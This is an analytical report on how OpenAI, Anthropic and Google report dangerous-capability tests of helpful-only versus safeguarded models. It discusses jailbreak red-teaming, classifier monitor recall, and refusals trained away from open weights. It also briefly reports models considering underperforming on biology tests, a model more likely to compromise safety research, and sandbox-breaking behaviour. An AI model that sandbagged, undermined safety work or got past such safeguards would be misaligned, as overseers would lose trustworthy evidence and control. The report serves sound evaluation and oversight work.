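Astra's threshold on this test is 54%, which OpenAI describes as an 80th-percentile expert's score. In the o3 card, 54% was the experts' consensus score. The Astra tests do not include the long-form questions, on which refusals had made the most obvious difference. OpenAI had warned in the o3 card that the long-form test was close to saturation, meaning models scored too high for it to distinguish between them.

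### ChatGPT agent and the turn to safeguards

Until mid-2025, OpenAI's main argument for releasing a model was that it was not capable enough to cause severe harm. OpenAI said that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but could not enable non-experts to create one, because they would also need hands-on laboratory skills. In the o3 card, it repeated a warning from the deep research card that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, but still placed o3 and o4-mini below the High threshold.

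For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI built and tested a monitor that could block answers about biological and chemical threats. Testers spent about 1,000 hours trying to get dangerous answers from the models and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. OpenAI then ran the monitor's blocking rules on these conversations. The rules missed four, giving a *recall* (the share of dangerous conversations caught) of 98.7%. The test did not include attackers who change their approach after a block, and OpenAI relied on human monitoring to deal with them.

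These models were below High, so the framework did not require a Safeguards Report. If the monitor had performed badly, OpenAI could still have argued that its performance did not matter because the models were not dangerous enough.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution treated it as High. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, so this was the first time OpenAI's case for releasing a model rested on its safeguards.

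The ChatGPT agent card describes monitoring in two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, then a slower reasoning model checks whether their content is dangerous. OpenAI reported recall of 96% for the first stage and 84% for the second. If the second figure applies only to content the first stage flags, and the two stages miss content independently, the whole system would catch about 81% of dangerous content.

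OpenAI tested the new monitor and the one for o3 on different material, and recall depends heavily on how difficult the examples are, so the difference in recall is not evidence that the new monitor was worse.

OpenAI also let outside experts attack the system. The UK's AI Security Institute found seven "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests, and OpenAI then worked to fix them. As the remaining safeguard, OpenAI could suspend the accounts of users it caught seeking dangerous help and, in extreme cases, notify the police.

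This evidence is much more relevant to determined misuse than a second ProtocolQA score would have been. It also has a limit that capability scores don't, because finding seven universal jailbreaks shows that the safeguards had at least seven serious flaws, but not how many remain after the fixes.

### Why OpenAI trained gpt-oss for misuse

Most of these safeguards are useless if a developer releases the model's weights. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI can't monitor how people use their own copies, block their requests or withdraw the models later. Anyone with enough skill can also train the models to stop refusing requests.

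A helpful-only version would have been too weak a test, because an attacker could remove the refusals and then train the model further on the skills needed for an attack. OpenAI did this itself with the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, training one version on biological tasks with web browsing and another on hacking challenges.

According to OpenAI, neither version of gpt-oss reached the High threshold, and both performed worse than o3, which was also below High. OpenAI used this result to argue that even a well-equipped attacker could not easily turn gpt-oss into a High model. The argument holds only if OpenAI's training was at least as effective as what attackers could do over the following years with better methods and more data.

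Stein-Perlman had accused OpenAI of ignoring its 2023 promise to test versions of its models trained for specific kinds of misuse. OpenAI kept that promise with gpt-oss, the case where such testing matters most. OpenAI's main evidence that the model was safe was again a lack of capability, as it had been before ChatGPT agent.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI treated GPT-5's main reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry and used a similar two-stage monitor. It first applied the High level to cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, again as a precaution. By July, it applied the High level to its cheaper models too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), all three models in that family, Sol, Terra and Luna, had High capability in both areas.

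Some later results are hard to combine because OpenAI used different settings for different tests. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports capability tests run at maximum reasoning effort, to find out the most the models could do. It reports safety tests, such as those for prohibited content, run at the lowest setting, because most people use the models that way. Each choice makes sense for its purpose, but a reader can't combine the capability score from one setting with the refusal rate from the other to work out how much help a user would get.

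A model's name does not always identify a single version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* introduced new versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT, while the July versions remained in its coding tool, Codex, and in ChatGPT Work. A score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" is therefore ambiguous without the month.

Outside testing found a weakness in Sol's biology safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best models on the same test refused more than 90%. Sol answered 99% of harmless requests.

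### Astra's biology results

OpenAI ran separate biology tests on Astra for the High and Critical thresholds. A model is Critical if it could help experts develop new threats or carry out the whole process without human involvement. OpenAI reported results from the helpful-only version of Astra only for the Critical tests.

| Biology test | Main model | Main model, refusals counted as successes | Helpful-only model | Threshold |
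|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | | | | |
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | – | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | 41.36% | 45.37% | – | 54% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | – | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 63.46% | – | 36.4% |
| **Critical** | | | | |
| Packaging of modified viruses | 0.528 | – | – | 0.600 |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | – | 0.35 | 0.60 |
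| Coronavirus entry into cells | 0.42 | – | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of bacterial viruses (lower is better) | 13.13 | – | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Helpful-only scores for the High tests would have shown how much of the large increase on the laboratory-knowledge test came from refusals of questions that Astra could answer correctly. They would not have changed OpenAI's decision. Astra's adjusted scores were above the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High anyway.

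The Critical results are more informative because OpenAI wanted to show that Astra was *below* this level, and a low score from a model that refuses can't show that. The helpful-only model also scored below the threshold on all three tests for which OpenAI reported its results, which makes refusal a much less likely explanation for the low scores. OpenAI set these thresholds provisionally, with advice from 14 outside experts, and said choosing them was difficult.

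SecureBio also had access to a helpful-only Astra. In one test, it asked the model to reproduce biological AI models from published papers. Astra's versions reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, SecureBio tested how well models could evade the checks that companies use to stop customers from ordering dangerous DNA. The two helpful-only models scored almost the same, with 0.728 for Astra and 0.726 for Sol. Astra produced the first answer SecureBio had seen get full marks, although SecureBio's experts doubted that the method would be practical.

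SecureBio tested the safeguards on a version of Astra with protections in place. It refused 82.9% of the requests that it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for Sol, and answered 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. Astra's refusal rate was still below the 90% that SecureBio had reported for the best models in its testing of Sol.

### Astra with and without its cyber restrictions

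After rating Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI planned to limit advanced cyber work to a group of testers at first. It then planned to widen access for defensive work through Daybreak Blue, a programme that lets vetted security professionals use the model with fewer refusals.

The card includes results for the same tasks with standard access and with Daybreak Blue. One task was to write a "proof of concept", a program that shows that a security flaw can be exploited. Another was "red teaming", in which the model attacks a system with its owner's permission.

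| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The second column for Astra shows that restrictions account for nearly all of its low score of 2.4% on the standard product. Testing only that product could therefore make Astra seem almost incapable of writing exploits. This comparison is close to paired reporting, but the Daybreak Blue figures are not pre-mitigation results, because the programme keeps monitoring and some refusals in place. On a separate test of advanced cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue access.

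Judging by the results, OpenAI's tests of Astra's full hacking ability had far fewer restrictions in practice. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which models try to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI thinks Astra may have seen some of these flaws in training, and saw it solve one task by recalling a different flaw from memory. On flaws that became public after its training data ended, Astra succeeded in 31.5% of cases.

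OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser, without giving it any ideas or directions. After 29 hours, it had found previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack on a version that lacked some security features. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

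OpenAI does not label these capability scores "helpful-only" or "launch candidate". The scores can't have come from a product with the standard restrictions fully applied, because that product almost never completed exploit requests. But readers can't tell whether OpenAI trained the refusals away, switched off the classifiers or gave the model the same access as a trusted user.

The card's list of elicitation methods adds to this uncertainty. For o3, OpenAI listed custom training (for example, to create a helpful-only model), scaffolding and prompting. For Astra, it lists only scaffolding and prompting as examples, even though it used a helpful-only model for some of the biology tests.

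### How OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards

The card summarizes the internal Safeguards Report, leaving out details that might help attackers. The summary includes results for refusals, jailbreaks, monitoring and red teaming. In one test, OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts that other AI models had written to get past refusals. Astra resisted 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the most severe biology prompts, Astra resisted 98.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 10.3%. OpenAI cautions that the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models, so the comparison exaggerates how vulnerable those models were in ordinary use.

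OpenAI also used ExploitBench to judge how serious a jailbreak was. It first checked whether the jailbreak got Astra to give prohibited help, and then whether Astra could still perform well on the hacking tasks, because some jailbreaks get past a model's refusals but make its answers too poor to be useful. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which safeguards had blocked their requests. But OpenAI found new ways to get help with exploits in its own searches, and it added mitigations against them.

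This method combines a capability test with an attack, so it answers the objection that repeated capability tests leave out jailbreaks. If OpenAI published the ExploitBench scores of jailbroken models as well as its conclusions, readers could see how much capability the models retain under each attack.

OpenAI says it may restrict, suspend or ban accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help, but it gives no figures for how many it has banned or how quickly it acts.

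OpenAI's shorter announcement, *Safety overview* (2026), focuses even more on safeguards than the card does. Six of its seven main points about Astra concern robustness, alignment or monitoring. The first is that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, but the overview includes no scores from the capability tests and doesn't mention Astra's High rating in biology.

### OpenAI's releases after Astra

OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra card on 22 September. The card reports only one score for each model on each of the four High biology tests, without separate raw and adjusted scores. Sol scored 79.2% on the laboratory-knowledge questions, just below the 80% threshold. OpenAI treated both models as High. It did not test Luna for Critical biology because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the High tests.

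A week later, OpenAI added *dots*, agents that run on Astra and keep working for long periods. It relied on Astra's existing capability results and ran new tests of how the agents behave and how well they resist attacks. In one test, OpenAI sent the agents 16,600 malicious emails and recorded no successful attacks.

### Did accounts of safeguards replace paired scores?

OpenAI has largely stopped publishing paired results, from before and after safety mitigations, on how much its models help with known biological threats. It published both sets of results on several tests for o1 and o3. For Astra, it published estimates from one safety-trained model and a long account of its safeguards. The Astra system card does include new paired results for more advanced biological abilities, because OpenAI still needed to show that the model lacked them.

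Earlier cards gave few cybersecurity results both with and without mitigations. The o1 card has only post-mitigation results for its hacking puzzles, with a success rate of 13% at the professional level. The o3 card has some results with and without refusals, but only on the simulated networks, where no version succeeded without being given part of the solution. Astra's results with and without Daybreak Blue show more about the effect of restrictions than either card does.

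The distinction matters less for AI self-improvement, because requests to fix software or train another model are unlikely to trigger refusals. In the o3 card, OpenAI reported that a helpful-only model scored 71% on one software test, and it used launch candidates for most of the others. For Astra, it reported a single score of 78.05% on finding bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments. OpenAI continued to report capability results in this area, rather than replacing them with evidence about safeguards, because its models were still below the High threshold.

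Persuasion and nuclear weapons don't fit the claim. The o1 card has four tests of persuasion and three of nuclear and radiological knowledge. In one of the nuclear tests, nine experts held 42 conversations with a pre-mitigation model. Their final ratings were medium risk for 10 conversations and low risk for 32. The safety-trained o1 refused all the prompts that had produced medium or high ratings, and OpenAI lowered its risk rating in this area to "low". This was one of the card's clearest examples of what safety training had achieved. The preparedness sections of the o3 and Astra cards have neither capability scores nor an account of safeguards for persuasion or nuclear weapons, which OpenAI had removed from its Tracked Categories.

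## What does Anthropic publish about its helpful-only models?

Anthropic has tested helpful-only versions of several generations of Claude and publishes some of their scores, mainly on tests related to known biological weapons. It seldom publishes the safety-trained model's score on the same test. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says it did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the final model, although it expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

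### From "low-refusal" versions to helpful-only models

Bowen and colleagues say Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 and 3.5. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* describes a less direct method for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. Anthropic tested the safety-trained model and measured how often it refused on different topics. It then used "internal research techniques", which it did not explain, to get answers without refusals and estimate how a helpful-only version would have performed. Anthropic warned that the estimate might be too low, because safety training can make a model hedge even when it answers.

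Anthropic published no scores from the weapons and hacking tests. It reported in three sentences that the model was more capable than Claude 3 Opus in risky areas, stayed below the company's thresholds, and belonged at ASL-2. The AI Safety Levels (ASL) are Anthropic's graded safety standards, and the company considers models at ASL-2 not to pose a risk of catastrophic harm. One chart in the addendum includes a helpful-only model, but the chart shows human raters' preferences. On harmlessness, the raters preferred the helpful-only model to Claude 3 Opus only 17% of the time.

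Anthropic was publishing far more by February 2025, when its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet included about twelve pages on tests of autonomy and hacking alone.

The Claude 4 card of May 2025 includes an *uplift trial*, an experiment that compares people who have a model's help with people who don't. *Human uplift trials* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, summarises the design. Groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute found no such trial at the six other developers it examined. The trial did not include a third group using Claude with its safeguards in place, which would have shown how much help the safeguards withheld.

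Anthropic kept building helpful-only models after that, including versions of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The table classifies particular tests by reporting pattern, but three rows describe only what Anthropic reported in a card's summary.

| Model | Date | Subject of the test | Version tested | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | Dangerous capabilities | "Low-refusal" version | Pre-mitigation only, with few details |
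| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Weapons, hacking, autonomy | Safety-trained model, with refusals worked around | Verdict without figures |
| Claude 4 | May 2025 | Acquiring a biological weapon | Claude with safeguards removed | Pre-mitigation only |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Hacking | Model with and without safeguards | Paired, in words (summary) |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Known biological weapons | Earlier helpful-only version | Pre-mitigation only |
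| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Novel biological design | Final model, classifiers off | Post-mitigation only, for refusal training |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June 2026 | Hacking | Final model, classifiers off | Post-mitigation only, plus a count of Fable's blocks on one test |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Influence campaigns | Helpful-only and fully trained models | Paired, in words (summary) |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Influence campaigns | Helpful-only version | Pre-mitigation only (summary) |
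| Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Finding known software flaws | Mythos, which has looser safeguards than Fable | Post-mitigation only |

### How Anthropic tests snapshots

A *snapshot* is a copy of a model that the developer saves at some point in training. Anthropic explained its method in the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026:

1. It runs dangerous-capability tests throughout training to see how the model's abilities develop.
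2. It tests several "helpful, honest, and harmless" snapshots, which have had broad safety training.
3. It tests several helpful-only snapshots.
4. It tests the final release candidate.
5. On agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task over many steps, it runs each snapshot several times.

Anthropic checked 1,000 transcripts for refusals and low effort, according to the card as quoted by Mowshowitz. They came from four versions of the model: two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only snapshot. If Anthropic drew equally from all four, only about 250 came from the helpful-only version. A low overall refusal rate could therefore hide a higher rate in that version, which matters most for a pre-mitigation result.

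For Mythos 5, Anthropic says it generally bases its final judgement on the release candidates and on trends during training, together with evidence such as uplift trials and outside testing. Testing many versions protects the company against a misleading result from any one of them. Readers benefit less if the company publishes only the highest score. Here are invented results for two models on the same test:

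| Version | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First helpful-only snapshot | 70 | 61 |
| Second helpful-only snapshot | 64 | 66 |
| Safety-trained snapshot | 52 | 70 |
| Release candidate | 42 | 69 |
| **Highest score** | **70** | **70** |

Safety training appears to suppress much of Model A's ability and none of Model B's. A reader who saw only the two scores of 70 could not tell the models apart or know that Model B's score came from a safety-trained snapshot.

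The highest score also tends to overstate true ability because of chance. If five snapshots have the same true ability and each score has a standard error of 4 points, the highest of the five will exceed the true figure by almost 5 points on average. That margin is reasonable for a safety decision, but it makes model generations harder to compare if the number of snapshots changes.

### Labels in the Mythos 5 card

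In the June 2026 card, Anthropic states which version it used for each group of biology tests, rather than giving only the highest score. It used an earlier helpful-only version for the automated tests on known weapons, the red teaming and the uplift trials. For the automated tests on novel weapons, it used the final Mythos 5 because the model rarely refused those tasks.

The individual results don't carry these labels. For example, Anthropic reports that "Mythos 5" scored 0.56 on a virology test with images, compared with an expert average of 0.221. Readers have to go back to the methods description to learn that this score belongs to the earlier helpful-only version.

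The missing comparison matters for one result. On a long task about acquiring a pathogen, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the 0.81 of its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that earn marks. It also saw the helpful-only version sometimes consider refusing or underperforming on dangerous biology tasks, but judged this too rare to affect its conclusions. Running the final model on the same task would have shown whether the drop was peculiar to the helpful-only version, though it would not have established the cause.

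### One model with two sets of safeguards

Like the 5.1 versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model in two configurations. Anthropic initially gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes Mythos 5 as the same model "with the safeguards lifted in some areas". It is not a helpful-only model, because it still has the safety training of the final release.

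This arrangement would make paired reporting easy, since Anthropic could run every test on both products. On hacking, it gives scores only for Mythos. Anthropic explains that Fable's classifiers detected hacking in all of these tests and handed the work to the weaker Opus 4.8, so Fable's results would be nearly identical to that model's. The Opus 4.8 scores can therefore serve as a rough substitute:

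| Hacking test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average share of exploit stages reached | 78% | 69% | 40% |
| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a full exploit | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a limited ability to write to memory | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |

By this estimate, Fable's safeguards withhold about 80 points of ability on the Firefox test but only 6 on CyberGym. Much of that difference depends on how good the fallback model is. A stronger one would shrink the difference even if the classifiers blocked the same requests.

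The estimate also assumes that a fallback happens. Anthropic's apps switch to Opus 4.8 automatically, but the Messages API, which programmers use to build on Claude, blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Fable could therefore score close to Opus 4.8 on a hacking test in the app and close to zero through the API.

ExploitBench tested Fable directly and reports that the model's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns in tests that allowed up to 300. This is good evidence that the classifiers detect undisguised attempts to write exploits. It doesn't show how much Fable had achieved before the safeguards flagged it, or how well the classifiers would detect disguised attempts.

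Anthropic kept both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos when it upgraded the model on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 "with safeguards disabled".

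In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that most of the requests no longer blocked were harmless. The drop alone can't confirm Anthropic's claim, because a classifier that missed more attacks would also block fewer requests.

### The verdict on Mythos 5 without safeguards

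Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce human expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon.

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as CB-1 and concluded that it fell short of CB-2, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It still thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also thought that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting access to those abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model.

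Its strongest piece of evidence for CB-2 was an exercise in which six teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

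Anthropic took the result to suggest that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but the evidence is thin. All the teams had the model, so nobody measured the specialists' advantage without it, and the time saved is an estimate. With only six teams, a little luck could have changed the order.

The evidence against CB-2 was that Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and showed poor judgement, sometimes identifying flaws in a plan but carrying it out anyway. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work.

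The verdict also depends on how Anthropic words the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objects that Version 3.3 of Anthropic's safety framework made CB-2 harder to reach. He says the earlier description covered any model that could "significantly help threat actors" with novel weapons, while the new one requires the model to replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 without safeguards seems to meet the older wording. Readers who compare only the verdicts on successive models could therefore miss an increase in capability.

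The threshold still had no clear numerical limit in November. In a later, similar exercise, graders estimated that the teams' submissions would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not reach CB-2, but asks Anthropic to explain what higher number would have changed its conclusion.

### How Anthropic measures safeguards

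ASL-3 is the stricter standard that Anthropic applies to models it treats as CB-1. It requires classifiers that block dangerous requests in real time, as well as stronger security for the weights. Anthropic's report on these safeguards draws on large-scale red teaming of earlier classifiers, tests of release candidates and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic concluded that the classifiers greatly increased the time and skill an attacker needed, and found that even a successful jailbreak could make the model much less capable. Testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic said it had remedies.

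This evidence is not on the same scale as the capability scores, and the same is true of the evidence in OpenAI's two reports. OpenAI partly modelled the structure of those reports on Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic used a more careful design for Fable 5. It wrote offensive hacking tasks that models as capable as Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, then asked testers to get Fable, or a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, to do them. A failure was therefore likely to come from a refusal or a block rather than a lack of ability.

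Anthropic concluded that jailbreaking Fable's cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". But within a few hours, testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that worked on single-question hacking requests. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic was more worried about universal jailbreaks. Readers therefore need to know which tasks a jailbreak unlocked as well as how long it took to find.

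In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards were about as robust as Fable 5.1's and that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category. Anthropic also tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production, and Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This result shows how much Anthropic now relies on classifiers outside the model, but it doesn't measure how the product behaves with those safeguards in place.

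### System cards and Risk Reports

Anthropic has changed how it publishes test results under its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), several times. In 2024, it put the full tests of Claude 3 Opus in a separate evaluation report. It did not repeat the full set for Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the model had not reached the fourfold increase in effective computing power that triggers testing under the policy. Later, it moved the main dangerous-capability results into the system cards.

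Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, introduced *Risk Reports*. According to Anthropic, a Risk Report covers all of the company's models at the time and explains how their capabilities, the possible routes to harm and the safeguards relate to one another. A system card covers one new model and describes how it changes that assessment. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release, but not necessarily a Risk Report. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk analysis of a new model if it is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks the company has already analysed publicly.

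Anthropic still publishes scores from helpful-only models in its cards, but part of its argument about whether the safeguards are sufficient is now in separate Risk Reports, which may come out later. In the June card, Anthropic left a fuller account of the remaining risk from novel weapons to a forthcoming Risk Report, so people could use Fable 5 before they could read that account. By September, Anthropic was citing an August Risk Report for its conclusion that the risk from misaligned models was low.

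The new structure also lets Anthropic say less about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold if it has the safeguards that threshold calls for, because the answer then matters less to its overall assessment of risk. This makes sense for deciding on a release, but anyone following capabilities from one model to the next loses information at the point where the models become dangerous. As Anthropic describes it, the duty to publish an analysis doesn't specify which version of a model the scores must come from.

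Anthropic had reasoned that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could not automate AI research because the more capable Mythos Preview could not. It could not apply this reasoning to Mythos 5, which was more capable than any earlier model, so it had to assess that model afresh.

### The CAISS critique

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, reviewed Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. CAISS did not test the models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the findings.

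One criticism is that Anthropic reported declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". CAISS points to a test in which the UK institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. It also mentions weaker resistance to prompt injection and weaker handling of self-harm.

The card only partly supports this criticism. Anthropic's executive summary does not mention the sevenfold increase and describes the model's alignment as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but it does report "some regressions" on suicide and self-harm. On prompt injection, it places Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in some tests and reports the best result yet on an outside benchmark. CAISS found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers the problem common to the industry.

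CAISS also objected to a safeguard that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without notifying the user. Anthropic wrote in the card's first version, as quoted by a Hacker News reader, that its safeguards against developing rival AI models "will not be visible to the user". An outsider testing Fable on such work could have mistaken the safeguard's effect for a lack of ability.

Anthropic changed the safeguard on 11 June, two days after publishing the card. The safeguard now switches the request to an Opus model, and the apps notify the user. The changelog records the change without mentioning CAISS. The criticism is therefore accurate only for the original safeguard.

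CAISS's broadest complaint is that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results, because those results depend on Anthropic's own testing software, large computing budgets or settings that the public API does not offer. The card supports this complaint, since OSS-Fuzz is an internal test and only vetted partners could use Mythos 5. According to Simula, Anthropic had by then shut down both models worldwide because of a US export-control directive. CAISS credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about comparisons with other models and about test material that had leaked into training.

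The problem is worse for helpful-only results because the public never has access to those models. Anthropic says it gives outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Evaluators who get both could run the same test on each and make the comparison that Anthropic did not.

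## What do Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other developers publish?

Google, Meta and xAI publish more about dangerous capabilities than they did in 2024. But they seldom make clear whether the model they tested could refuse harmful requests, so their scores are harder to interpret than many of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and retrain, have disclosed the least, although pre-mitigation results matter most for those models.

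### Google from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.5

In 2024, Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities and published only post-mitigation results. Google noted that the model refused more often than earlier models, but Bowen and colleagues found no refusal rate in its documentation, so readers can't correct the scores for refusals.

Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro on their own examples, with no restrictions on the content. According to Bowen and colleagues, this made it trivial to remove the models' safeguards. Customers could therefore produce something close to a helpful-only Gemini 1.5, the version for which Google had published no results.

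In 2025, an AI governance expert called the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager" and "worrisome", Fortune reported. A Google spokesperson said the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". One expert worried that Google might then not publish separate results for versions it had trained further for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

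Google published figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed Google's quantitative results on CBRN risks, with scores from other AI models and some from people for comparison. The November edition of the institute's table describes Google's hacking tests, which included puzzles at undergraduate, graduate and professional level. Google also used a "key skills" benchmark that covers reconnaissance, building and using tools, and avoiding detection.

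Google calls its capability thresholds *Critical Capability Levels*, or CCLs. It sets an *alert threshold* below each CCL to identify models that may reach the CCL before the next assessment. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but Google concluded that the model had not reached the CCL.

Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, had reached the CCL for CBRN weapons, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. The general benchmark scores in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) came from the Gemini app, so they describe the finished product. This is useful for customers who want to know how well the app works, but a dangerous-capability score obtained in the same way would be post-mitigation.

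Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the models' safety metrics as robust and the models as much more helpful than earlier ones. Fewer needless refusals could explain part of the improvement in helpfulness, and could also have raised the models' scores on dangerous-capability tests.

### The versions of Gemini 3 Pro

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives much more detail about individual tests. Google says it tested the "final version" of Gemini 3 Pro and a "similar earlier version". These labels indicate each model's stage of development but not how it refuses requests. However, the final version is the one Google released, so its scores are post-mitigation with respect to refusal training.

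| Subject of the test | Version | Reported result | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, multiple choice | Final version | Significant gains on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions; no significant change on virology troubleshooting | Post-mitigation only |
| CBRN weapons, open-ended questions and red teaming | Similar earlier version | Mostly accurate, with little novelty and too little detail | Verdict without figures |
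| Hacking, 12 hard challenges | Final version | 11 solved, compared with 6 for Gemini 2.5 models | Post-mitigation only |
| Hacking, 13 complete attacks | Not stated | None solved from start to finish | Not stated |
| Manipulation of people | Several versions, including the final one | More effective than flashcards on most measures | Post-mitigation only for the final version |
| Stealth and awareness of its situation | Similar earlier version | 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 awareness challenges solved | Not stated |

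Google ran its full set of CBRN tests on the earlier version. It then compared the general capabilities of the two versions, found no important change and ran only limited further tests on the final one. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating weeks of work, but it doesn't show whether the earlier version was closer to a helpful-only model, because two versions with similar capabilities can refuse at different rates.

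The uncertainty matters most for the open-ended weapons questions. Google judged that the answers consistently lacked the detail a poorly resourced attacker would need. A model may leave out a step because it lacks the knowledge or because it was trained to withhold dangerous details, and only the first shows a lack of capability. Google also found missing or incorrect multi-step procedures in its red teaming, and errors are better evidence of limited knowledge than omissions.

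The model's answers to nuclear questions make a blanket refusal policy less likely. Expert testers found them generally accurate and actionable, though not much more useful than information already on the web. Outside testers rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as moderate, the second level on a scale from minimal to catastrophic.

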